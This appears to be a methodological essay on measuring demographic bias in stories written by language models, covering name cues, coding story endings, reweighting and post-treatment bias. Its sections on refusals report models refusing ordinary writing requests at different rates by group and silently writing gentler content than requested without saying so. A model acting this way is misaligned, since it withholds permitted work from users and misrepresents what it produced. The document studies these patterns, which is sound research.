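The meta-analysis found the most support for an explanation based on expectations, mainly for tasks that people regard as masculine. In this explanation, observers who expect a man to do well on such a task can attribute his success to a stable cause, such as ability. If they don't expect a woman to do well, they may attribute her success to an unstable cause, such as luck or special effort. The bias would therefore depend on the task as well as the person's gender.

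Swim and Sanna found that the way experiments measured explanations also affected the strength of the results for every cause except effort. If observers have to choose one cause or divide a fixed number of points, giving more weight to ability leaves less for luck, so a real difference in one cause can appear as a difference in both.

The four options in *Talent or Luck?* compete in the same way, since a higher probability for one leaves less for the others. The score d also adds effort and ability, so it would be the same for a man described as gifted and a woman described as hard-working. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two could reveal further stereotypes. With stories, a researcher can avoid both problems by asking separately whether each story mentions talent, effort, difficulty and luck, since a story can mention all four or none.

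### Names that also signal class or age

Matched prompts differ in only one cue, but that cue may suggest several attributes. Names are the most common example. Economists popularised their use in 2004 with a study that sent employers fictitious CVs under names associated with Black or white Americans, and many tests of language models use the same design. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a name rarely represents only one attribute, because it can also suggest class and cultural background.

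Morla and colleagues checked this by asking models what they inferred from the names used in the study's test. The models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and their impressions of social and economic status varied with race. A difference in how models respond to two sets of names therefore reflects everything the names suggest. Names can also signal age. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it tested favoured names associated with women, older people and white people, as well as more popular names.

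The two language students from the beginning, Margaret (70) and Maya (25), have names that suggest different generations even without the stated ages, and perhaps different ethnic backgrounds too. To isolate age, the researcher should give both characters the same name and change only the age. A name common in both generations, such as Anna, would work better than Margaret, which might seem unusual for a 25-year-old.

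Researchers can vary class separately from gender. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) does this with Spanish first names, using Agustina and Agustín for high status and Nayareth and Byron for low status, so that it can measure gender and status independently. To compare gender alone, it uses names without a strong class association, such as Daniela and Rodrigo.

Using several names per group also helps. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, rotates names at random within each group and measures how much the results vary from name to name. If results vary about as much between names within a group as they do between groups, the researchers will not interpret the difference between groups. *Talent or Luck?* uses five names for each combination of gender and group, but some names appear on both the men's and women's lists: Pema for Buddhists,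 Amrit for Sikhs, Yuki for Japanese characters and Li for Chinese ones. This overlap weakens the comparison of women and men in those groups.

Names are only one kind of demographic cue, and other kinds can lead to different conclusions. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels across 14.8 million prompts. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped. The size, and sometimes the direction, of the apparent bias depended on the cue. A study that uses one type of cue should therefore describe its result in terms of that cue, as in "a difference between stories about Jamal and stories about James".

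In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and patients who differed only in name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction, but the models favoured whichever candidate was listed first, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study. The models also nearly always recognised an obvious test as a test. These results are a reason to request each story in a separate conversation and, if a story has two characters, to vary which one the prompt names first.

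Vohra and Ravikiran also planted artificial disparities of known size to confirm that their method could find them. This check would also be useful in a study of stories, particularly one that finds no difference. A researcher could add the word "anxious" to a random tenth of one group's stories and see whether the analysis detects the added difference.

### Endings that seem more likely for one group

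Some endings are more plausible for one group than for another in a given setting. A model may write that a 70-year-old drops out of a marathon without giving a reason, but add an injury when the runner is 25. The injury could then explain why one runner seems more anxious than the other.

Researchers can find such cases by stating the ending in the prompt and leaving the character's identity open. Masoudian and colleagues did this for some of the children's stories they generated, asking for a happy, neutral or bad ending and letting the model choose the characters. If stories about a failed marathon are mostly about old people, that ending probably isn't neutral with respect to age. A researcher can easily run this check for each setting before generating the full set.

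Dropping every setting that fails the check would make the groups easier to compare, but it could remove the bias the study is meant to measure. In the human research, the effects were clearest on tasks where people expected women and men to perform differently. In the Reddit conflicts, the effect of the other person's gender was stronger in disputes about communication and relationships than in family disputes. It seems better to include some settings that favour each group's stereotype and some that favour neither, and to report the gap for each kind.

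The researcher can also specify the cause of the failure, for instance by having both runners drop out with a twisted ankle. This makes the two plots much more similar, so any remaining difference in the descriptions is easier to attribute to age. But the researcher can then no longer study one of the more interesting questions, whether the model would write that the older runner failed because of their body and the younger runner because of bad luck. A study with enough stories could leave the cause open in half of the prompts and specify it in the rest.

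## Checking and adjusting the endings after generation

A model asked for a story in which a student fails an exam may still write one in which the student passes, or end the story before the results come out, so researchers have to check how each story actually ends. If one group has more unhappy endings, researchers can adjust the comparison in several ways, but all of them depend on labeling the endings correctly, and some can introduce a new bias.

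### Finding out how a story ends

The coder, whether a person or a program, needs a question with a factual answer. "Does the student pass the exam?" works better than "Is this a happy ending?", because readers can reasonably disagree about whether an ending is happy when the student fails but feels relieved. The possible answers should include "partly" and "unclear", so that the coder doesn't have to force an open ending into "yes" or "no".

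People agree much less when the question is about tone. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (Pauli, Barrett and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models write persuasive messages and political arguments for female and male readers. Overall, people who compared pairs of texts from one of the models found the texts for women warmer and those for men more practical, but they often disagreed about individual pairs. One agreement score was only 0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

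Few researchers can pay people to read thousands of stories, so a language model often codes the endings and people check a sample. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) used this approach on responses to hostile prompts about different groups. A keyword search picked out the obvious refusals, about 72% of the responses, and a language model sorted the rest into refusals, partial refusals and compliance. On a sample of 500 responses, the labels had an F1 score (which penalises both missed cases and false alarms) of about 92% when compared with those of two graduate students. Story endings are probably harder to code than refusals, which tend to use stock phrases.

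Even a coder with high overall accuracy can distort a comparison if its errors fall mostly on one group. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 happy and 100 unhappy stories, and for both groups the model calls the character anxious in 10% of happy stories and 50% of unhappy ones. The coder labels all of A's stories correctly but labels 20 of B's happy stories as unhappy. B then appears to have 120 unhappy stories, and the character is called anxious in 52 of them. That is 43%, compared with 50% for A, so the coder has created a gap of 7 points despite labeling 95% of all the stories correctly. Researchers should check a sample from every group and report the error rates separately.

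### Coders that respond to the identity cue

Uneven errors are a realistic worry because automatic coders can score the same sentence differently when only the name changes. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) demonstrated this in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. They wrote 8,640 short sentences from templates such as "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking", changing only the name or a gendered phrase such as "my sister". They ran the sentences through 219 systems that 50 teams had entered in a competition.

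Of the 36 systems that rated how positive a text was, 29 scored sentences with European American names higher, 4 scored those with African American names higher, and 3 showed no significant difference. The average gaps were small, at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the largest single gap was 0.34. A shift of 0.03 would change the label only for stories near the cut-off between happy and unhappy. These systems are old, and most were far simpler than today's language models.

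Newer models can show the same weakness. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whether a person telling a joke to someone else meant well. They scored "malicious" as +1, "uncertain" as 0 and "benign" as −1. For jokes that didn't mention identity, the average score was 0.27 to 0.77 higher, depending on the model, when an able-bodied person told the joke to a disabled person than when the roles were reversed. Across all pairs of identities, the average difference was between 0.07 and 0.20.

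Some of that difference may be defensible, since people also consider the speaker when they judge a joke. But whether a student passed an exam doesn't depend on who the student is, which is another reason to ask the coder about facts rather than motives or mood.

Researchers can also hide the identity cue by replacing names, pronouns and ages with neutral terms before the coder reads the story. Pauli and colleagues did this by hand to test whether their automatic judge, GPT-4o, was reacting to gendered words. Such words appeared in 98% of the arguments for female audiences and 73% of those for male audiences, but in only 11% of the personal messages to women and 13% of those to men. Replacing these words doesn't remove every clue. Llama 3.3, for example, used "empower" nine times in its messages to women and never in those to men. In a story, a mention of grandchildren would give away the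 character's age.

A second check is to show the coder the same story twice, changing only the cue, and see whether the label changes. This applies Kiritchenko and Mohammad's test to the researcher's own coder. The coder should read each version separately. When Pauli and colleagues showed GPT-4o two messages side by side and then swapped their order, only 75% of its judgements stayed the same.

### Why sentiment is a poor substitute for the ending

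Running a sentiment classifier on the whole story takes less work than coding the ending, but it measures the story's overall tone rather than its outcome. If a student struggles for nine sentences and passes in the tenth, the text is mostly negative even though the ending is happy. GPT-4's film plots often followed this pattern. Scoring only the last paragraph helps a little, but a model can also write an unhappy ending in gentle, hopeful language.

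Whole-text scores also mix the characters together. If a worried patient and a cheerful visitor share a story, the average describes neither. *Bias of AI-generated content* (Fang, Che and colleagues, 2024) dealt with a similar problem in generated news by scoring only the sentences about each group. It compared these scores with those for the original *New York Times* or Reuters article under the same headline, to keep the topic the same. Scoring a story's sentences by character would separate the patient from the visitor, but the scores would still measure the wording, not what happens to each character.

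The most serious problem is that the sentiment score depends on the words the researcher wants to compare. In an extreme case, a classifier might rate a story as negative exactly when it calls the main character anxious. All of the negative stories and none of the positive ones would then contain the word, so comparing the groups within each category would show no difference, even if the model called one group anxious twice as often after the same failure. Real classifiers use many words, so the effect is weaker, but adjusting for sentiment can still remove part of the bias the study is meant to measure.

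### Adjusting for unequal endings

If the ending labels are reliable, the simplest adjustment is to compare the groups separately within each kind of ending. This shows the gap between groups in stories that end in failure, and it requires no assumption about how common failure should be. It becomes awkward when there are many settings and several kinds of ending, with only a few stories for each combination.

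A regression can combine them. With two groups and two endings, the basic version is:

Rate of "anxious" = a + b × (group B) + c × (failure) + d × (group B and failure)

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies to the story and 0 otherwise. In the earlier balanced set, the rates were 10% after success and 30% after failure for A, and 12% and 45% for B. So a is 10%, b is the 2-point gap between the groups after success, c is the 20-point increase for A after failure, and d is the 13-point interaction.

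Many analyses would include the group and the ending but leave out the last term. The regression then estimates a single gap for both endings, which is a weighted average of the gap after success and the gap after failure. That average is 8.5 points with equal numbers of successes and failures but 3.3 points with nine successes for every failure, even though the language model writes about each group the same way in both cases.

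Researchers can safely add other features to the regression if they chose them before the model wrote anything, such as the setting. Story length is not safe to include, because the identity cue may have influenced it.

Standardisation makes the weights explicit. The researcher chooses a common mix of endings, q(o), and calculates the rate that each group would have with that mix:

Standardised rate for g = sum over o of q(o) × P(w given o, g)

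In the earlier example where the groups differed in both endings and descriptions, the unadjusted gap was 18 points. With an even split of endings, A's standardised rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 30% = 20% and B's is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%, a gap of 15 points. The gap is 3 points if both groups are weighted by A's mix of endings, and 12 points if both are weighted by B's.

Which of these mixes to use depends on the study's question. An even split suits a study of how the model describes failure, and the model's usual mix suits a study of what readers will typically see. The researcher should choose before looking at the results, since the largest of these gaps is five times the smallest.

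### What reweighting costs

Standardising is equivalent to weighting each story. If 180 of a group's 200 stories end well and the researcher wants an even split, each happy story gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each unhappy one a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. An unhappy story then counts as much as nine happy ones, so chance details in the 20 unhappy stories strongly influence the result.

The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted stories would give the same precision:

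Effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 200, and their squares add up to 180 × 0.31 + 20 × 25, or about 556. The effective sample size is therefore 200² / 556, or about 72, which is almost two thirds smaller than the actual sample. If only 4 of the 200 stories end badly, the effective sample size falls to about 16.

This formula slightly overstates the precision here because it assumes the word's use varies as much in happy stories as in unhappy ones. If the word appears in 10% of happy stories and 30% of unhappy ones, the standardised rate has a standard error of 5.2 points, compared with 2.7 points if the researcher had generated 100 stories of each kind. Generating more unhappy stories usually costs little, so reweighting makes most sense for collections that someone else has published.

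Weighting doesn't work if an ending never occurs for one of the groups. If B has no failure stories, there is no rate of "anxious" after failure to put into the formula. A regression without the last term would still produce a figure. In the regression example above, it would add A's 20-point increase to B's 12% and predict 32%, although the model would use the word in 45% of such stories. The increase comes entirely from group A, so the prediction assumes that failure affects both groups equally, which the study should be testing.

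### Matched biographies on Wikipedia

Another way to adjust is to match each story about one group with a similar story about the other. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (Field, Park and colleagues, 2021) does this with human-written biographies, where a person's occupation can skew comparisons much as a story's ending can. The words most typical of men's biographies included "season", "League" and "club" because Wikipedia has more biographies of male footballers, not because editors leave out women's football careers.

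Field and colleagues collected 444,045 English biographies of living people. For each article about a woman, for example, they looked for the article about a man that had the most similar Wikipedia categories, so an American actress might be paired with an American actor. Rare categories such as "American short story writers" counted for more than common ones such as "Living people". The method also corrected for the number of categories each article had, because counting shared ones alone favours long articles with many. The researchers discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common.

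After matching, the sports words disappeared from the top of the men's list, leaving mostly words such as "himself" and "wife". The results for article length changed too. The table compares the average word count of articles about three groups with that of articles about other Americans.

| Group | Before matching | After matching |
|---|---|---|
| African American | 902 against 711 | 943 against 959 |
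| Asian American | 738 against 711 | 792 against 854 |
| Hispanic or Latino American | 973 against 711 | 1,017 against 1,027 |

Before matching, the Wikipedia articles about all three groups were significantly longer than the comparison articles. After matching, only the difference for Asian Americans was significant, and it had reversed, with their articles shorter than those about people with similar careers.

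The same approach could pair stories by setting, type of failure and severity as well as by outcome, but it would have the same limits. Field and colleagues can control only for traits that editors recorded as categories, and their method can't detect bias in how editors assign them. Their conclusions also cover only people who have a close match. They don't treat the remaining differences as proof of editor bias, since newspapers and society may also contribute.

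Their test of the method would transfer well to stories. They repeatedly drew 1,000 articles at random and matched them to other articles. Since a random sample has no special trait, a good method should leave hardly any difference between the sample and its matches. A researcher could similarly split one group's stories in two at random, adjust the halves as if they were different groups, and check that no gap appears.

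### The danger of discarding stories

A model may write a happy ending when the prompt asked for failure. Deleting such stories can invalidate the comparison, because the identity cue may have affected which stories missed the requested ending.

Experiments on people have the same problem when researchers exclude participants who fail a manipulation check. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, reviewed 75 articles with experiments in three leading political science journals. In 35 of them, researchers had dropped participants or adjusted the results using something the experiment could have changed. This can bias the results by any amount in either direction.

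They demonstrated this with an experiment in which 1,182 people read a short biography of a state judge. Half also read that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered people's willingness to keep her in office by 0.21 on a four-point scale. But the endorsement seemed to raise support by 0.26 among people who said afterwards that the judge's politics were close to their own, and to lower it by 0.46 among everyone else.

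Both of those estimates are biased. The endorsement made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who felt close to her after reading about it were more conservative than those who felt close to her without reading about it. The researchers assigned the endorsement at random, but selecting people by an answer they gave afterward meant comparing different kinds of people.

Deleting stories can do the same. In this invented example, a researcher asks for 200 stories of failure about each group, half mild and half severe. The model calls characters anxious equally often in both groups when the failure is the same, but gives 60 of group B's severe cases a happy ending.

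| Failure requested | "Anxious" if the story ends in failure | A's stories that end in failure | B's stories that end in failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Severe | 60% | 100 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

If the researcher deletes the 60 softened stories, 80 of A's 200 characters are anxious (40%), compared with 44 of B's remaining 140 (31%). This gap arises only because the model wrote fewer severe failures for B, not because it describes B's failures more calmly. Equal deletion rates wouldn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The model might soften illnesses for old characters and redundancies for young ones, leaving stories about different misfortunes.

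Sorting the stories by their actual ending has the same weakness as deleting those that missed the requested ending, so the adjustments above can't fully correct a set in which the model often didn't produce the requested ending. The safest main analysis compares all the stories by requested ending, including those that ended differently. This shows what the model produces when someone asks for a failure. A separate table should give the share of stories in each group that followed the request.

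### Do models refuse or soften more for some groups?

Whether this matters depends on how much refusals and softened endings differ between groups. In the study of persuasive writing, none of the 13 models refused to write personal messages. When asked for 150 political arguments per audience gender, ten models refused at most 1.3% of the requests, but the other three refused many, and more often when the audience was female.

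| Model | Refused, female audience | Refused, male audience |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 64.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 46.0% | 40.0% |

In a simple comparison of the two columns, only GPT-5's gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. Pauli and colleagues left these three models out of their analysis of the arguments. They also dropped ten prompts for all the remaining models, which kept the two sets matched. But the dropped prompts included arguments about gender quotas and gender-neutral bathrooms, so the results don't cover some of the topics where a difference between female and male audiences seems most likely.

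Kim and colleagues found much larger gaps in refusal rates using 80 joke templates, half of which asked for mockery or an attack. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher for jokes by a wealthy person about a poor person than for the reverse. For GPT-4o, the gap between jokes by white people about Black people and the reverse was 43.8 points. Grok 4 had much smaller gaps for most pairs, but its gap between those same two kinds of jokes was still 25 points.

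They also recorded a category called "implicit alternative", which matters more for stories than open refusal. The model writes something gentler than the user asked for, such as an uplifting joke instead of a belittling one, without mentioning the change. The equivalent in a story would be an unrequested happy ending, which a search for refusal phrases would miss.

Khorramrouz and Levy's prompts were also hostile. One was a request for an essay on why a group shouldn't hold important jobs. Three models generally refused more often when the target was Mexican, Jewish or transgender than when it was American, Canadian or French, though the differences between genders were not significant in GPT-4o. A request for a story about a failed exam is far milder, so the gaps in refusal rates would probably be smaller.

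There is less evidence from ordinary story prompts. Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, asked three older models for stories and character descriptions. In pilot tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash refused about a third of the prompts, so the researchers turned off its safety settings. The remaining refusals depended more on the type of prompt than on the group. Outside creative writing, *VISTA* (2026) reports that the image model Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of requests about pictures of Asian people and 35.4% of those about pictures of Black people. But four of the six models tested refused at most 2.2% of requests for any group.

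Small differences between groups are hard to interpret without a baseline. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) found that refusal rates varied even between assigned personas with similar meanings, so a gap between "woman" and "man" is more convincing if it exceeds the gap between two ways of saying "woman". None of these studies measured how much more often a model softens a requested unhappy ending for one group than for another, which is the figure a researcher would need most.

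### What to do with the missing stories

Researchers who send matched emails to employers or officials have a similar problem, because they can judge the tone of a reply only if they get one. Coppock (2018), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, reanalysed a study in which election officials answered 70.5% of emails from people with non-Latino white names and 64.8% of those from people with Latino names. Replies to Latino names were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but the comparison left out the officials who ignored Latino names.

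One alternative is to count missing emails as not friendly. The gap is then 6.1 points, which is significant. This makes sense for emails, since ignoring someone isn't friendly. It works less well for stories, because a story the model refused to write has no character to rate as calm or not.

A second alternative is to keep only matched pairs in which both officials replied. This gave a gap of 5.6 points, but it assumes that the same officials would have replied if the names had been switched. This assumption is easier to defend with matched prompts, because the researcher can run the same prompt with both identities. In the invented example, the model writes a failure for both groups on 140 of the 200 prompts. On those prompts, A's rate of "anxious" is also 31%, so the false gap disappears. But a model's output varies from run to run, so the researcher should repeat each prompt and keep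 only those where the model nearly always follows the request with both identities.

The third approach is to calculate the widest range of differences that the data allow. For the emails, this ran from 66 points less friendly to 65 points more friendly, which is too wide to be useful. In the story example, 60 of A's stories have no counterpart in B, but the researcher doesn't know which 60. If all of them contained "anxious", A's rate on the remaining prompts would be 14%, and if none did, it would be 57%. The difference between B and A could be anything from +17 to −26 points. Such a wide range is a good reason to reduce the number of missing stories before the main study starts.

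A pilot study can do this by testing each setting without an identity cue and dropping those in which the model tends to avoid writing a failure. With people, measuring something before the experiment can itself change how they respond. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses the resulting trade-off formally. A language model that starts each story in a new conversation has no memory of the pilot, so testing the settings does not affect the later stories.

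## Group differences that remain when the ending is the same

Suppose Margaret (70) and Maya (25) both pass their language exam, and a classifier rates the two stories as equally cheerful. Margaret's grandson draws up her timetable and drills her on verbs, and the teacher is amazed when she passes. Maya draws up her own timetable, and nobody is surprised. A comparison of endings and sentiment would find no difference. Regard, which measures a character's social standing, might not differ either, since both women come across well. But the stories differ in who organised the studying and in whether other people expected the woman to pass.

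Several studies have looked for these differences. None of them had models write stories with the same ending about characters from different groups, so they are better evidence of which differences to look for than of how large those differences are when the ending is the same.

### Who solves the problem and who helps

The most direct evidence comes from *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, which collected 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each prompt asked for a 500-word story "for" an older adult, a younger adult or a person, on one of 22 everyday topics such as online banking, debt repayment and making friends. Each model answered each prompt three times.

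Claude Opus 5.5 then coded the stories one at a time, without seeing which model or prompt had produced them. It recorded the protagonist's age, who resolved the central problem, and whether anyone who gave substantial help was younger, older or about the same age.

| | Younger adult | No age given | Older adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median age of protagonist | 23 | 30 | 72 |
| Protagonist resolves the problem | 57% | 68% | 46% |
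| Someone from another generation helps | 30% | Not reported | 55% |

The 11-point gap in how often younger and older protagonists solved the problem was not statistically significant. A test that treated every story as independent would give a p-value of about 0.03, but the researchers resampled the three answers to each prompt together. This was sensible because the answers resemble one another. For example, Gemini named 64 of its 66 older protagonists Arthur.

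The results for each model explain more than the pooled figures. Each cell gives the rate for younger protagonists, then for older ones.

| Model | Protagonist resolves the problem | Help from another generation | Help from someone of similar age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58%, 58% | 25%, 41% | 31%, 8% |
| GPT-5 | 48%, 47% | 48%, 76% | 32%, 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64%, 33% | 19%, 50% | 26%, 17% |

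Nearly all of the gap in problem-solving comes from Llama, the oldest of the three models. In GPT-5's stories, younger people helped three quarters of the older protagonists, who still solved their problems as often as the younger protagonists did. A test should therefore record separately whether protagonists receive help and whether they solve their problems. Counting agency words, as Muthukumarana and colleagues did, measures neither, because a character described as bold can still have someone else solve the problem.

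The gap in help from another generation has the same direction in all three models. The paper reports no p-value for it, but chance is an unlikely explanation, because the 25-point gap would be about three standard errors even if each set of three answers counted as one story.

Overall, though, older protagonists got only slightly more help. Adding the two kinds of help and averaging over the models gives about 60% for younger protagonists and 64% for older ones. The main difference is who helps. Younger characters have friends and colleagues as well as mentors, while older characters mostly have younger relatives and other younger people. The stories may portray a lack of friendships in old age as much as dependence.

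Mentioning an age at all may also matter. Protagonists solved the problem in 68% of the stories with no age in the prompt and 57% of those for a younger adult, a gap as large as the one between young and old. Yet most protagonists in the stories with no age in the prompt were also young adults, and only 6% were between 40 and 59. The phrase "for a younger adult" might suggest a lesson about growing up, with a mentor. The researchers acknowledge that a model could also read it as a description of the intended reader.

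The researchers didn't check the coding against human readers. The prompts left the endings open. Claude labelled each ending as positive, negative or ambivalent, but the paper doesn't analyse those labels. It reports only that stories about older adults often ended positively. Some of the difference in help could therefore come from different endings, which the researchers could test with the labels they already have.

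### Help that takes over

The researchers also read a selection of the stories about younger and older adults for recurring themes. In one GPT-5 story, a grandson enlarges the text on his grandmother's transit app and teaches her the touchscreen gestures. In a Gemini story, a daughter decides to renovate her father's longtime home for his safety. In another, an automated refrigerator says, "I have locked the protein drawer for your protection."

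After the grandson helps, the grandmother can travel by herself, but after the daughter helps, the father no longer gets to make a decision about his own house. A coder who recorded only whether the character received help would code both stories the same way. Younger protagonists more often received advice and then decided for themselves. The paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how common this contrast is.

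Psychologists call this warm but controlling treatment benevolent ageism. Sentiment scores are poorly suited to detecting it because the daughter's words are affectionate. A coder would have to check who made the decision and whether the older character wanted the help.

### Who the helper is

In *Despite her age*, the prompt set the character's age but not who helped. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) instead used prompts with a helper and someone in need, such as a star student who mentors a struggling one, and left the choice of characters to five models from 2023. The full set contains 500,000 stories of up to 100 words, half of them from prompts without such unequal roles.

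They measured the difference with a subordination ratio:

Subordination ratio = P(group given the subordinate role) / P(group given the dominant role)

A ratio above 1 means the group appears more often as the person in need. The table shows this ratio for individual names in the school stories.

| Name | Star student | Struggling student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 364 | 13,580 | 37 |
| Juan | 12 | 2,213 | 184 |
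| Jamal | 40 | 211 | 5.3 |
| Sarah | 10,925 | 5,939 | 0.54 |
| John | 5,239 | 3,005 | 0.57 |

Many of these stories could pass a check for equal outcomes. In one by Claude 2.0, Maria has recently moved from Mexico, and John tutors her in Spanish, her first language. She ends up excelling, and he is glad to have helped. In a ChatGPT 4 story, Ahmed's grades soar and he credits his success to his mentor, Charlie. Both students in each story do well and the wording is warm, but one gets credit for the other's success. Shieh and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate stereotypes and didn't count how often the helper got the credit.

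The wording of the prompts may exaggerate the ratios, because the prompts describe the helper as "American" and give the person in need no nationality. If a model associates "American" with names such as John, it will tend to make John the helper even if it doesn't associate any group with needing help. That would still be a stereotype, but about who is American rather than about who needs help.

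The same problem affects *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Global Majority Nationalities* (Nguyen, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), which identifies 9,710 of these stories with characters from outside the United States. It reports that subordinate portrayals of minoritised nationalities were more than fifty times as likely as dominant ones. But an American already held the dominant role, so few roles other than the subordinate one were open to a foreign character.

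Nguyen and colleagues therefore generated another 292,500 stories with GPT-4.1 Nano, replacing "American" with each of 195 countries. They conclude that the bias towards the United States persisted, but only 172 of the new stories included a character from a country other than the one in the prompt. A cleaner test would give both characters a nationality, swap their roles in half of the prompts, and specify that the struggling student passes.

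### Success as a surprise

*Despite her age* takes its title from a Llama story about career growth, which includes the line "Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change". The line praises Margaret, but "despite" implies that women her age usually aren't eager. A Gemini story contrasts Arthur's "Innovation Lead" award with the retirement plaque people might have expected him to get. The researchers found these lines by reading the stories, and again don't report how many contain something similar.

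An earlier study, *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), found a related pattern in flattering descriptions. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to describe people of a given race and gender, with prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." In the 2,700 descriptions they collected, they looked for words that distinguished each group from a default group, which was white people for race and men for gender.

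Like lift, a raw frequency ratio can be misleadingly high for rare words. The method avoids this by adding a small amount to both counts, based on how common the word is in the rest of the collection. It then divides the difference in log-odds by its standard error:

z = (log-odds of the word in group A − log-odds in group B) / standard error

Suppose a word appears 40 times in 10,000 words about one group and 10 times in 10,000 words about another, and the adjustment adds 5 to each count. The difference in log-odds is about log(45/15) = 1.1, with a standard error of √(1/45 + 1/15) = 0.30, so z is about 3.7. If a word appears three times for one group and never for the other, and the adjustment adds 1 to each count, z is only about 1.2. Cheng and colleagues kept words with a z above 1.96. To count as typical of Black women, a word had to exceed that threshold in comparisons with both white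 people and men.

The descriptions were very positive, with average sentiment scores of 0.83 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for GPT-3.5 on a scale from −1 to 1. None of the distinguishing words that Cheng and colleagues list was negative. Yet "strength" and "resilience" were typical of descriptions of Black women, and "petite" and "delicate" of descriptions of Asian women. Cheng and colleagues argue that constant praise for resilience makes hardship seem a normal part of Black women's lives and puts the burden of coping on them. The prompts did not mention hardship, so the idea came from the models.

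In GPT-3.5's output, "independent" was also a distinguishing word only for women. Cheng and colleagues suspect this came from attempts to reduce bias. Calling only women independent has the same effect as "despite her age", because it suggests their independence is worth remarking on. In a smaller set of 450 stories, "determined", "dreams" and "worked hard" were typical of groups other than white people and men. The prompts didn't fix the endings, so the model may have given those groups more plots about overcoming obstacles.

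These models are now old, but a newer paper, *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, found that models still gave Black personas a story of resilience, though less often when the prompt used an interview format.

Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026), in *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, compared social media posts that three models wrote as disabled people with Reddit posts by people with disabilities. The generated posts were much more upbeat and often left out the difficulties that the real ones described. People may be more likely to post on Reddit when something is wrong, which could account for part of the gap. That doesn't affect a second comparison, between the posts written as disabled people and generated posts whose prompts mentioned no disability. Careers and entertainment featured disproportionately in the latter, so a model can make a disabled character sound happy and still give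 them a narrower life.

Asking only for happy stories would not remove any of these patterns. It might make them more common, because a story about an unexpected triumph needs a happy ending.

### Excuses for failure

Two characters can also fail in the same way for different reasons. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, Park, Min and colleagues (2026) noticed this in generated images. They gave six image models 140 short scenarios, half in English and half in Korean, and asked for a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic of each. Each scenario describes two people and a trait or event that applies to one of them, without saying which.

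In one scenario, an optometrist and a truck driver agree to raise money for their church, and one does very well while the other is useless. When the models made the truck driver the one who failed, they described him as confused or incompetent, whereas they described a failing optometrist as having a busy schedule or a heavy workload.

This striking example comes from a single scenario. Park and colleagues illustrate it with one figure and don't say how many images followed the pattern. Each model seems to have drawn each prompt once per format, so the English version would have produced only eight storyboards and comics from the four commercial models. The two open models mostly didn't follow the details of the prompts.

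In the full text of the scenario, which the researchers print for a follow-up with video, the unsuccessful person mixes up dates and forgets tasks. Models that portray this person as incompetent are therefore following the prompt, but they added the optometrist's workload. In the follow-up, the truck driver failed in six of eight videos, and one model added canned laughter after his failure. The researchers don't report whether the two videos in which the optometrist failed gave an excuse.

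The reason for an outcome matters even when the model avoids the expected stereotype. In another scenario, one of two former roommates, a blind person and a nurse, relies heavily on others. Seven of eight videos gave this role to the nurse, which counts as the opposite of the stereotype about blind people. But the nurse tended to rely on a supervisor at work, while the blind person needed help making coffee or walking down the street. In the storyboards and comics, the nurse was a woman who depended emotionally on others or relied on a man.

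The study's main figures measure who gets the role, not who gets the excuse. On average, the commercial models gave the stereotyped answer in about 26% of photos and 44% of comics, and Park and colleagues conclude that narrative formats bring out more bias. However, comics seem mainly to lead the models to give a clear answer, whether or not it fits the stereotype. Images that didn't settle the question fell from 62% of photos to 18% of comics, and images with the opposite of the stereotype rose from about 11% to 37%. Among images that gave a clear answer, the stereotyped share fell from about 70% to 54%.

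*Talent or Luck?* fixed the outcome but didn't use stories, and nobody seems to have counted the excuses in a large set of stories about the same failure.

### What to record besides sentiment

The studies differ in how much of the plot they controlled.

| Study | What the prompt fixed | Endings |
|---|---|---|
| *Despite her age* | Topic and age | Open, often positive |
| Shieh and colleagues | Who helps and who needs help, but not their identities | Open, positive in the main examples |
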